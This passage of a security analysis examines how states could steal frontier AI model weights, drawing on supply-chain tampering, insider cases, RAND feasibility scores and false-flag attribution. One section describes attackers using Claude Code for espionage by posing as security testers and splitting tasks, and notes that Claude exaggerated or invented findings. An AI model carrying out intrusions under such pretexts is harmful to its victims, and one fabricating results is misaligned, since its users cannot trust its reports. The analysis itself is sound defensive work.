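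Parts of the secret had already come out. In 1992, Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he apparently knew nothing about the rigging. The Baltimore Sun reported on the company's links to the NSA in 1995. Many governments kept buying the company's machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought them, so the operation missed two of the targets that mattered most to its owners.

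Israel used a similar approach for an attack. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded almost simultaneously, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. Front companies had sold Hezbollah the devices with explosives hidden in the batteries. The Washington Post reported that the walkie-talkies had been arriving since 2015, and that for nine years Israel used them only to eavesdrop.

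Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track its members' phones, but the switch made it dependent on a supplier that Israel controlled. According to press reports citing unnamed officials, Israel set off the devices when it did because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the tampering. This fits the timing model, which predicts that an attacker will use a weapon when its chance of surviving unused suddenly drops.

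| Operation | Under way by | Public knowledge | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted routers | June 2010 | May 2014 | Leaked documents |
| Crypto AG under joint ownership | 1970 | February 2020, with earlier suspicions | Leaked CIA history |
| Walkie-talkies in Lebanon | 2015 | September 2024 | Israel set them off |
| Pagers in Lebanon | Early 2024 | September 2024 | Israel set them off |

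None of these operations became public because a customer inspected a device and found the alteration. Some customers, particularly governments, may have found one and kept quiet to avoid embarrassment. Even so, the cases give little reason to rely on checking equipment when it arrives. The alternative is to control where it comes from, which is difficult for a company whose data centres depend on suppliers around the world.

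Altered equipment can also remain in use after the reason for suspecting it is gone. A vendor can send every customer a clean version of poisoned software within days, but a customer with altered hardware has to find and replace each device.

### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

A state that can't get into a network may be able to recruit someone who already works there. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees, neither of whom needed to exploit a software flaw. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East and received a luxury watch and about $300,000. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up private information on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of critics of the Saudi government.

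The New York Times reported that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah, so the company's own monitoring may have missed him. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him and put him on leave. A US jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

Few analysts would have ranked Saudi Arabia among the world's leading hacking powers in 2015. But by approaching Twitter employees personally and using money, it got data that a more capable state might have had to hack the company to obtain.

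### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began copying confidential files in May 2022 and moved more than 500 of them to a personal cloud account over roughly a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files covered the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models. None of the accounts of the case mentions stolen model weights.

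According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. A few months after he began copying, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting it, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

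Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023 and questioned Ding. According to the indictment, after then learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, it searched its records and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google had therefore recorded the theft as it happened, but nobody recognised it until Ding's own conduct prompted the search.

In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the trade secret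 convictions.

The judge's ruling depended on what Ding knew between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files. The Justice Department had pointed to his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure, but he did not apply until late 2023.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding also faces two years of supervised release and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that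 Ding is appealing his conviction.

As things stand, Ding is a thief who hoped to build a business, and no court ruling still in force treats him as a Chinese agent. That makes the case more worrying in one respect, because if a fairly clumsy amateur could copy files from Google for about a year, an employee with a foreign intelligence service's training and patience could probably do better. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge, who in August called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", though at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen.

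### North Korean IT workers

North Korea places its own people in remote technology jobs under false or stolen identities, and they send most of their pay home. Helpers in the employer's country often receive the company laptop and keep it connected so the worker seems to be there. One helper, Christina Chapman, ran a "laptop farm" from her house in Arizona. US prosecutors said her scheme had placed workers at more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

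These workers become employees with real accounts, unlike a caller who impersonates an employee for ten minutes. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median case went undetected for 122 days, the same as for espionage. The security-training company KnowBe4 was luckier in July 2024, when a new hire tried to load malware on a company laptop almost as soon as it arrived. A worker who just did the job would have been much harder to detect.

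Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but their access can serve other purposes. In June 2025, US prosecutors said that one scheme had reached restricted technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. When an intelligence service is behind such a worker, the victim's salary payments fund an operation that the service would usually have to pay for itself.

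### How the methods compare

These cases suggest a rough comparison.

| | Close access | Altered equipment | Human agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Travel, staff and radio equipment | High at the start, then low for each extra customer | A bribe, or less than nothing if the victim pays a salary |
| People at risk | A few officers near the target | Few near the target, though a supplier's unwitting staff may suffer | The agent and any local helpers |
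| Reach | One site at a time | From one shipment to over 100 governments | Whatever the agent's job gives access to |
| Chance of discovery | High during the visit, low afterwards | Low for years, but one find can expose every device | Depends on unusual behaviour and tip-offs |

The neighbour attack doesn't fit the first column well, because it put nobody at risk near the target and could be repeated in another city the same week. Remote hiring has similarly changed human operations. A North Korean worker never has to enter the country, although someone like Chapman has to live there.

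### What RAND's experts considered feasible

On RAND's feasibility scale, a score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. RAND counts eight methods in its text as feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but its table of scores shows nine. The difference may be military takeover, which scored above 1 only for OC5.

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
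|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over the organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Breaking physical hardware protection | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels, such as leaked electromagnetic signals | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deliberate back doors in access-control products or methods | 1 | 2 | 2 |
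| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *For comparison:* bribery | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| *For comparison:* extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| *For comparison:* planting a portable device | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *For comparison:* direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The ninth method is model extraction, or reconstructing a model from its answers. The other eight all involve physical access, people or doctored products. But the last four rows show that attackers other than states can also use some physical or human methods. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and the experts thought that even amateurs had a 20–40% chance of planting something similar.

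A score of 1 doesn't mean that an attack is impossible, either. If ten criminal groups each had a 10% chance of getting past a company's physical access controls, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 65%.

The North Korean workers serve a state, but placing each one takes little more than a stolen identity and a helper, which costs far less than the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. This can be reconciled with the low OC3 score for placing a candidate because RAND counts an attack as successful only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. Most of the workers got ordinary remote jobs, and it would be harder to get one onto the team that runs a frontier model.

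In RAND's later study of research ideas, the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human methods highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For model weights, by contrast, the earlier experts had given bribery and extortion a 1 for both OC1 and OC2. A researcher can reveal an idea in conversation without realising it, but a thief who wants terabytes of weights needs an employee who has access to the file and is willing to copy it.

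All these scores are rough, and probably least reliable for the methods discussed here. RAND says the experts' answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human agents, and much less on ordinary hacking. The experts did come to agree that insiders were a significant risk.

### Scale and arrests

There are good reasons to doubt that states will use these methods often. One software exploit can work against hundreds of companies in a week, while a team in a hired car can attack only the building next to it. Repeated trips also increase the risk of arrest. If each trip carries an independent 10% chance of arrest, a service that makes 50 trips is almost certain to lose at least one team. Human agents can lose their nerve, change sides or boast to investors. A state that can get in with a phishing email has little reason to accept these limits and risks. This may explain why the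 methods are rare in the statistics more simply than secrecy does.

This argument is strongest for routine spying on many companies. It applies less to stealing frontier models, because only a handful of companies train them and a thief needs to succeed at only one, once. An intelligence service that would never risk 50 trips might accept a 10% risk for a single trip to the right building. RAND also points out that estimates of what an attack costs from scratch can mislead, because a state that already has the infrastructure pays much less for each new operation. Trained officers and existing front companies would reduce the cost in the same way.

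Individuals have also received most of the penalties. Abouammo and Chapman went to prison, while Alzabarah got home and the Dutch let the GRU officers leave. The United States has recently tried to punish those who benefit as well. In February 2026, it used for the first time a 2022 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that the first targets were Operation Zero (the broker that bought Trenchant's tools), its alleged owner and a related company.

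In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. It said that one of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Such sanctions could deter a company that needs American banks or customers, but an intelligence service doesn't need them.

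An intelligence service runs even less risk of arrest in its own country when it sends people into a building, questions employees or taps a cable. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and that weights are significantly harder to protect where the local services have a history of operating against organisations in their own country. A developer that puts an office or a data centre in such a country therefore makes the riskiest methods described here much easier for that country's spies to use.

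## Ordinary tools and false flags as disguise

A spy who breaks into a network from another country will usually leave some traces, but may be able to disguise them as routine administration or another group's work. An AI developer that finds a phishing email and some free hacking software on its network has to judge whether it caught a weak attacker or saw only part of a strong one's activity.

### How investigators attribute an intrusion

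Attribution means working out who carried out an operation, which investigators do by comparing its traces with those of earlier operations. According to Talos, the research team of the network equipment maker Cisco, these traces include the attackers' methods, victims, infrastructure and malware. An attacker can withhold or forge any of these clues.

| Clue | Why it can identify a group | How an attacker can withhold it | How an attacker can forge it |
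|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Programmers reuse their own work | Use built-in or widely shared tools | Copy code from another group's malware |
| Infrastructure | Groups reuse servers and hosting companies | Send traffic through hijacked home routers | Work from another group's servers |
| Working habits | Teams keep to certain hours and routines | Work when the victim's staff work | Imitate another team's hours or language |
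| Targets | They reflect what a government wants | Attack unneeded victims as well | Attack a rival state's usual targets |

Recorded Future, a threat intelligence firm, says that comparing code helped link the WannaCry outbreak to the North Korean group Lazarus. Code comparison also connected Lazarus to the theft from Bangladesh's central bank, through a shared function for erasing files. But the firm warns that software can measure exactly how much code two programs share, while interpreting the result takes an expert. Both authors may have started from the same free program, or one may have copied the other.

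A clue loses much of its value if others can copy it. In an invented example, suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a certain group was responsible. They then find a code feature that appears in 90% of that group's malware and 1% of everyone else's, which raises the chance to about 91%. If forgers had copied the feature so often that it appeared in 10% of other malware, the chance would rise only to 50%.

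Governments may also have evidence from intercepted messages or informants, which a forger can't fake just by editing a file. Talos notes that organisations with such evidence may be the least willing to share it, because sharing it could expose their sources. Investigators also have no standard scale of confidence, so two companies may mean different things by "high confidence".

### Living off the land: Volt Typhoon

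Living off the land means working inside a network with the administration tools already installed there. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), published with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies, describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, did this in American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. China denies involvement.

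The agencies found signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. That means it entered those networks by about early 2019, some four years before the agencies first publicly described its activity in May 2023. Five years is far longer than Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage cases, though it applies only to some victims and isn't an average.

Volt Typhoon usually got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device at the edge of the network. It often used published exploit code for known flaws, but could also find and exploit zero-days. It then looked for an administrator's password and used it to move through the network as a member of staff would.

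Several habits explain why so few traces remained:

- The group rarely used malware once it was inside, so security software had little to recognise.
- It logged in with valid accounts, and in some cases may have avoided using them outside normal working hours.
- It selectively deleted log entries.
- It routed its traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices.

Once it had working passwords, the group did little beyond learning about the network and checking that it could still get in. In one case, it probably copied the database of staff accounts and their scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. CISA and its partners thought the group's targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying, and concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. At one water organisation, it spent nine months working its way to a server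 next to the control systems, where it may have had access to saved connections to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

Volt Typhoon's disguise wasn't perfect, as the group sometimes used recognisable hacking tools and investigators recovered evidence such as a server's command history. CISA advises organisations to keep their logs in a central system, where an intruder who controls one machine can't easily delete them. An AI developer would also need to know how its administrators normally work, because each of the group's logins could look legitimate on its own.

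### Commodity tools

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The testers share much of their software, and criminals and spies can get the same programs. An investigator who finds one of these tools therefore learns little about who used it.

Turla, a Russian espionage group, used several public and leaked tools. Symantec's *Waterbug*, named after the company's term for the group, describes campaigns in 2018 and 2019 against 13 organisations in ten countries. Turla used Meterpreter, a public program for controlling someone else's computer, and disguised it as an audio file. It also used Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords from Windows computers, and combined four Equation Group tools, including EternalBlue, into one program. The Equation Group tools had been among the rarest American tools until the Shadow Brokers leaked them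 and made them widely available.

Security software often recognises the standard versions of these programs, so a careful attacker modifies them. The changes can identify the attacker, though. Turla removed almost everything from Mimikatz except the function it needed and wrapped the result in packing code that Symantec had seen only in Turla's malware. The packing code helped Symantec recognise the group.

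### The campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes another operation built on commodity tools. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

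The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit.

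The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The code they wrote themselves mostly connected these tools to Claude. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Later models may make fewer such mistakes.

Outside security researchers criticised the report for leaving out evidence that others could check. It names no victims and gives no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses or file fingerprints, for other companies to search for on their own networks. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but the report doesn't explain why. Anthropic may have account records that it can't publish. The company sells AI for cyber defence, which the report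 recommends, so it had a commercial interest in the story.

The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain how it counted a unit of work. It could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so it may have missed work they did elsewhere.

If the attribution is right, using Claude was a strange choice for a state that wanted to stay hidden. The common tools told victims little about the attacker, but Anthropic, an American company, could examine every request the group sent to Claude. The group may have accepted this exposure because the operation required few resources and the accounts were easy to replace. If so, it was more likely a capable attacker saving effort than one trying above all to avoid discovery.

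### A forged fingerprint: Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware later called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Talos reports that the Games' website went offline, so people couldn't print their tickets, and that reporters' Wi-Fi failed during the opening ceremony. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* lists other victims, including the IT company Atos and two ski resort hotels.

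Investigators soon found clues that pointed to several countries at once. Talos collected them and explained why most proved little.

| Clue | Suspect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A file name like those in the Bangladesh bank theft | Lazarus (North Korea) | Already published |
| An unusual way of erasing large files | Lazarus | Already published |
| 18.5% of its code shared with a password-stealing tool | APT3 (China) | The tool was based on Mimikatz |
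| A function that creates encryption keys | APT10 (China) | One function, which another group could copy |
| Similar ways of spreading to NotPetya's | NotPetya's makers (Russia) | Relied on ordinary Windows functions |

The best evidence against Lazarus was a Rich header, a hidden list of the tools and components used to make a program. Microsoft's programming software adds one to most programs it builds. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component exactly matched one from Lazarus malware, and SecurityWeek reported that it matched no other files in Kaspersky's database.

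Kaspersky then compared the list with the rest of the file. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, which came out in 1998. But the file referred to a Windows component that didn't exist then, and its startup code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. When Kaspersky built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, the header was completely different, which showed that somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the file.

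A second copy of the component, which had a genuine header, supported this conclusion. According to its timestamp, it was built at 10:42 on 9 February, less than two hours after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels. It also lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting down a computer. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

The forged header showed that somebody wanted to blame Lazarus, but not who. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left that question open, but noted that the attackers' choice of hosting and VPN services resembled that of Sofacy, the Russian group behind the neighbour attack described earlier. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over the Olympic attack, NotPetya and other attacks. Sofacy is also part of the GRU, but the officers belonged to a different unit. The resemblance to NotPetya had therefore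 been a good clue, although Talos suspected that some of the NotPetya-like code had been planted to mislead investigators.

Kaspersky caught this forgery because the header didn't match the program's contents. The two would have matched if the attackers had built the whole program with Visual Studio 6. That would have taken more work, but investigators might have had no reason to doubt the header. Every false flag we know about eventually failed, so the known cases can't show how often false flags succeed.

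### Using another group's access: Turla

Turla went further than copying another group's code. In January 2018, it was inside the network of a Middle Eastern government target that the Iranian group OilRig had entered by November 2017. Symantec found that a server controlled by OilRig had delivered Turla's version of Mimikatz to a computer on that network.

Symantec considered that Turla might have used OilRig's server to frame OilRig, to confuse investigators or simply to get into the network. It also considered whether the version of Mimikatz was OilRig's, but the tool's packing code and its earlier use in a Turla attack made that unlikely. Deliberate framing is doubtful too, because Turla attacked other computers on the same network from its own servers. Symantec never saw how Turla first got in, but the timing suggests that it may have been through OilRig's server.

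In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a fuller account with the NSA's support. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) concludes that Neuron and Nautilus, two implants it had earlier linked to Turla, were very likely Iranian. The Iranians almost certainly didn't know that Turla was using their implants.

Turla had broken into the Iranians' systems and taken lists of victims, login details and the code for their tools. It tried the Iranians' implants on victims it already controlled, then used them on new victims. It also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries for an Iranian back door. The NCSC infers from the scanning that Turla didn't know everywhere the Iranians had installed the back door.

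These borrowed tools could mislead investigators even if Turla only wanted easy access. Someone who found Neuron might blame Iran for Russian spying, or assume that removing the Iranians would end the intrusion. (The next section covers what such mistakes do to estimates of a state's capability.)

An analyst at Symantec told CyberScoop in 2019 that she didn't expect hijacking other groups to become common, but did expect such deception from the most capable groups. Turla continued to hijack other groups. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) says Turla had used the tools or infrastructure of at least six others in seven years. Microsoft cites the US government's view that Turla is part of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists a Kazakhstan-based group among those Turla used.

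From November 2022, Turla also broke into servers belonging to a Pakistan-based group. It used that group's implants to reach Afghan government computers. In India, Turla mostly took data the group had already stolen, and Microsoft saw Turla move onto an Indian victim's computer only once.

### Three readings of a simple tool

A simple tool may mean that the attacker is weak, or that a strong attacker is saving money or hiding. The attacker's behaviour gives better evidence than the tool.

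| | Weak | Strong and saving money | Strong and hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Whoever is easy to break into | Organisations that have what it wants | The same, sometimes including small organisations that others depend on |
| Discipline | Makes mistakes that set off alarms | Careful enough to finish the job | Imitates staff and removes evidence |
| Patience | Takes what it can use quickly | Leaves once it has the files | May stay for years and do very little |
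| After eviction | Usually tries someone else | Tries the next cheapest route | Returns quietly, perhaps through access it had kept unused |

Volt Typhoon fits the last column well because it returned to the same organisations over several years. Turla seems to have been both saving effort and hiding.

Suppose a developer thinks that 90% of the intruders who use a certain free tool are weak, 7% are strong and saving money, and 3% are strong and hiding. It then finds that an intruder using the tool ignored customer records, searched only for where the model weights are stored, and worked during office hours. If 2% of weak intruders would behave like that, along with 30% of those saving money and 60% of those hiding, the chance that the intruder is strong rises from 10% to about 68%. These figures are invented, but they show how an intruder's behaviour can be better evidence of its capability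 than its use of an ordinary tool.

The choice of target is hard to fake, because a thief who wants a developer's weights has to go after them at some point. The target is less useful for telling a state from a criminal, since both might want a frontier model. Carelessness is also ambiguous. The North Korean hackers who attacked Axios were easy to notice, but they had little to fear from being identified.

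An attacker's behavior after eviction may be the most revealing evidence. The Russian intruders in Washington kept trying to return after Volexity found them, which would have been a poor use of time for someone willing to settle for any victim. But a developer can use this evidence only if it noticed the intrusion and removed all of it. If nobody seems to come back, the attacker may have given up, or may still be inside through a route the developer missed, as at OPM.

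### What disguise costs the attacker

Disguise takes time and limits what an attacker can do. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that covert cyber operations face a trade-off among speed, control and intensity, which is how severe the effects are and how many systems they reach. Attackers who move faster have less time to study the target, so they are more likely to make mistakes and be discovered. Affecting more systems gives more victims a chance to notice. Greater control requires longer preparation, and Maschmeyer cites evidence that Stuxnet took five years to develop.

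Maschmeyer studied operations meant to disrupt or damage systems, so the argument needs some adapting for theft. A thief who copies data slowly to blend in with normal traffic is exposed for longer. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. At 100 gigabytes a day, copying takes 20 days, and with a 5% daily risk of detection the thief has about a 36% chance of finishing unnoticed. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying takes 200 days, and even if the daily risk also falls tenfold, to 0.5%, the chance is still only about 37%. Slowing down helps much more if the daily risk falls further. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 82%. Slower copying also gives the developer more time to release a better model.

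Attackers who avoid leaving implants also have less control over their access. Volt Typhoon depended on passwords that victims could change, which helps explain why it kept stealing new ones. Turla borrowed access from other groups. Microsoft points out that those groups may not have compromised the victims Turla wanted, and that a careless group could trigger an alert that exposes Turla too.

Analysts disagree about how much these drawbacks matter. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors in concluding that such operations have limited usefulness. According to an article in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command does give up speed for control and intensity, so its operations take weeks or months. But the article attributes this to the command's organisation, which it inherited from the NSA, rather than to the technology. If so, a state organised differently could work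 faster while remaining careful.

AI could also speed up an intrusion, but fast activity is easier to notice. GTG-1002's system carried out several operations per second at its peak, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. If an attacker ran a stolen model on its own computers, no AI company would be monitoring its requests, so only the victims' defences could detect the attack.

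## What the absence of advanced attacks proves

A developer that has never found an advanced attack on its network may feel reassured. How reassured it should be depends on how likely it was to find one. Three things have to happen before such an attack appears in its records for a given year:

- A capable state uses an advanced tool against the developer (probability *u*).
- The developer notices the intrusion (probability *d*).
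- Its investigators recognise the intrusion for what it is, instead of taking it for a weaker attacker's work (probability *r*).

The chance of seeing nothing is therefore

1 − *udr*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *u* is 0.1, *d* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5. The chance of a clean year is then 98.5%. A developer that no state had ever attacked this way would also have a clean year, so a developer can barely tell the two situations apart. If it began with even odds between a 10% risk every year and no risk at all, one clean year would lower the probability of the first from 50% to 49.6%.

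Developers can learn more by pooling their records. Five developers that each keep watch for 20 years together have 100 target-years. If those years are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.985^100, or about 22%, and a starting probability of 50% falls to about 18%. This evidence is hard to collect because frontier developers haven't existed in their present form for 20 years. The pool would have to include other companies, and a state may want to steal from them more or less than from an AI developer.

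At the usual 95% confidence, even 100 clean target-years rule out only values of *udr* above about 3%. With *d* and *r* as before, each developer could still face a 20% chance of an advanced attack every year.

The formula also has no term for the exploits a state has. If a state is saving an excellent exploit for a more important occasion, its *u* is zero for now, and no number of clean years would reveal the exploit. A clean record is evidence of how often states have used such tools, and only indirectly of whether they have them.

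### Shared blind spots

The 22% assumes that each developer's chance of noticing is independent of the others'. But developers may buy the same security software and carry the same phones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the software they all use cannot detect a state's tool, and that if it can, each developer has a 60% chance of noticing the tool. A single developer's overall chance of noticing is still 30%.

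| Clean target-years | Chance if developers notice independently | Chance with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 22% | 52% |
| 300 | 1% | 50% |

With a shared blind spot, more years of the same monitoring can never bring the chance below 50%, but a different kind could, such as the Wi-Fi monitoring that exposed Operation Triangulation.

An attacker's decisions about which developers to target can also be linked. If a state attacks either all five developers in a given year or none of them, 100 target-years contain only 20 separate decisions to attack. The chance of a clean record then rises from 22% to about 32%, even if the developers detect attacks independently.

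### How long discovery takes

The longer ago an intrusion began, the more likely it is to have been noticed. Flame went unnoticed for at least two years, Stuxnet for at least two and a half, Triangulation for about four and the Equation Group for about 14. The average is between five and six years. If the risk of discovery were constant, an operation like these would have about a 16% chance of being discovered in its first year and 30% within two. Finding no intrusions from the past twelve months is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than finding none from the twelve months before.

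Four cases make a poor sample, and the Equation Group accounts for much of the average. The sample also leaves out undiscovered operations, so the true chances of discovery are probably lower. Cases like these can show that states had certain tools by a certain date, but not what share of such operations comes to light.

Estimates of how long intrusions usually go undiscovered differ widely. RAND states that most advanced persistent threats, meaning well-resourced intruders such as state hacking groups, go undiscovered for years. Mandiant's median for espionage cases in 2025 was only 122 days. The two estimates may describe different things, since many of Mandiant's cases were probably less advanced, and its median can't include ongoing intrusions that no one has noticed.

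Victims also often learn of intrusions from others. In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the organisation found the first evidence itself, up from 43% the year before; in the rest, someone else alerted it.

Investigators may fail to recognize an operation even after someone has detected it. The BRICKSTORM implant runs in the memory of network devices that have little storage, so investigators may find too few traces to confirm that an intruder was there. They can also attribute an operation to the wrong state. Turla used Iranian implants, so anyone who found them might have blamed Iran. Suppose two states each run 20 operations a year, and victims detect six of each. If the first state used the second's tools in two of its six detected operations and investigators were misled, they would count four operations for the first state and eight for the second. The second would look twice as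 active, and defenders would underestimate the first, which was better at hiding.

### What security firms find and publish

Most outsiders learn about intrusions from security firms, and a comparison of two leading firms gives some evidence of how much one firm sees. *A different cup of TI?*, by Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, compares the data that the two firms sell on attackers, such as server addresses and file fingerprints. Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* reports that the larger firm had 13% of the smaller firm's data, and the smaller firm had 1.3% of the larger one's. For 22 hacking groups that both firms claimed to track, the overlap was at most 4%.

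Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the firms collected their data independently, the larger one would have about 13% of what there was to find and the smaller one 1.3%. Together they would have about 14% and would have missed the other 86%. This probably overstates the gap if the firms have customers in different countries and so rarely look in the same places. Missing most of a group's servers is also much less serious than missing the group, and both firms knew about all 22 groups.

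Firms then publish only part of what they find. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay's *A tale of two cybers* examined 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. It argues that companies publish reports largely to attract customers, and so prefer cases with an unusual technique, a well-known victim or a well-known attacker. It quotes a researcher at a security firm who said that a publishable case needs something new, "for example a zero-day".

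The numbers fit that account. Only 82 of the 629 company reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as journalists and campaign groups, and 22 made them the main subject. Yet civil society made up 36% of the targets in one phishing campaign by APT28, the Russian group also called Sofacy. Company reports that named a state behind attacks on civil society blamed China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres also reported attacks by Mexico, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and others.

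This bias partly favours the sceptics. If firms like to publish zero-days, an advanced attack that a firm detects is more likely to become public than an ordinary phishing campaign. For an outsider, the formula needs a fourth probability, *p*, which is the chance that whoever recognises the attack makes it public. In the example above, if *p* is 0.2, the chance that 100 target-years produce no public report is about 74%. If novelty raises *p* to 0.8, that chance drops to about 30%, so the absence of reports is stronger evidence. These firms also heavily cover China and Russia, the countries American developers worry about most.

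But the same study contains an example of advanced tools that companies mostly missed or ignored. By 2018, the research group Citizen Lab had found servers for commercial spyware in 51 countries. One victim was Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident and student in Canada whose phone was infected with NSO Group's Pegasus. Only eight of the 629 company reports covered the use of such spyware against particular targets. Someone relying on those reports would have thought these tools were very rare.

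Coverage has since improved; Google's zero-day count now has a separate category for spyware vendors. The study also can't measure the full bias, because nobody has a complete list of attacks to compare the reports with, and independent centres have their own preferences.

### What RAND's experts vouched for

RAND tried to make up for gaps in the public record by including a few state methods on its experts' word alone, adding a similar public example where it could find one. Leaving them out would have meant assuming that whatever states had kept secret didn't exist.

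Readers can't check this testimony, and its value depends on where the experts got their information. Suppose an expert would vouch for a real method 60% of the time and for an imaginary one 10% of the time. If we start out 10% confident that the method exists, three experts vouching for it from separate sources would raise our confidence to 96%. If all three had heard of it in the same briefing, they would count as one expert, and our confidence would rise only to 40%. RAND doesn't say which case is closer to that of its experts.

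RAND developed its feasibility scores over several rounds, in which experts gave first estimates, commented on the tentative scores and then met in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Each published score is a rough centre of the opinions, so a 3 could mean that everybody chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

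RAND also disregarded scores that existing evidence directly contradicted. Its example is an expert who calls an attack infeasible for a class of attacker known to have carried it out. This is sensible, but in practice it can correct mostly scores that are too low, because no number of years without a known attack proves that the attack is infeasible.

The experts agreed much more about attackers up to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. One of the two attack vectors they disagreed about most was a standing supply of zero-days, which a large reserve would require. Some experts may have had secret knowledge that others lacked, or nobody may have known the answer. RAND's scores are a reason to take the possibility of a large reserve seriously, but they are weak evidence of how big any state's reserve is.

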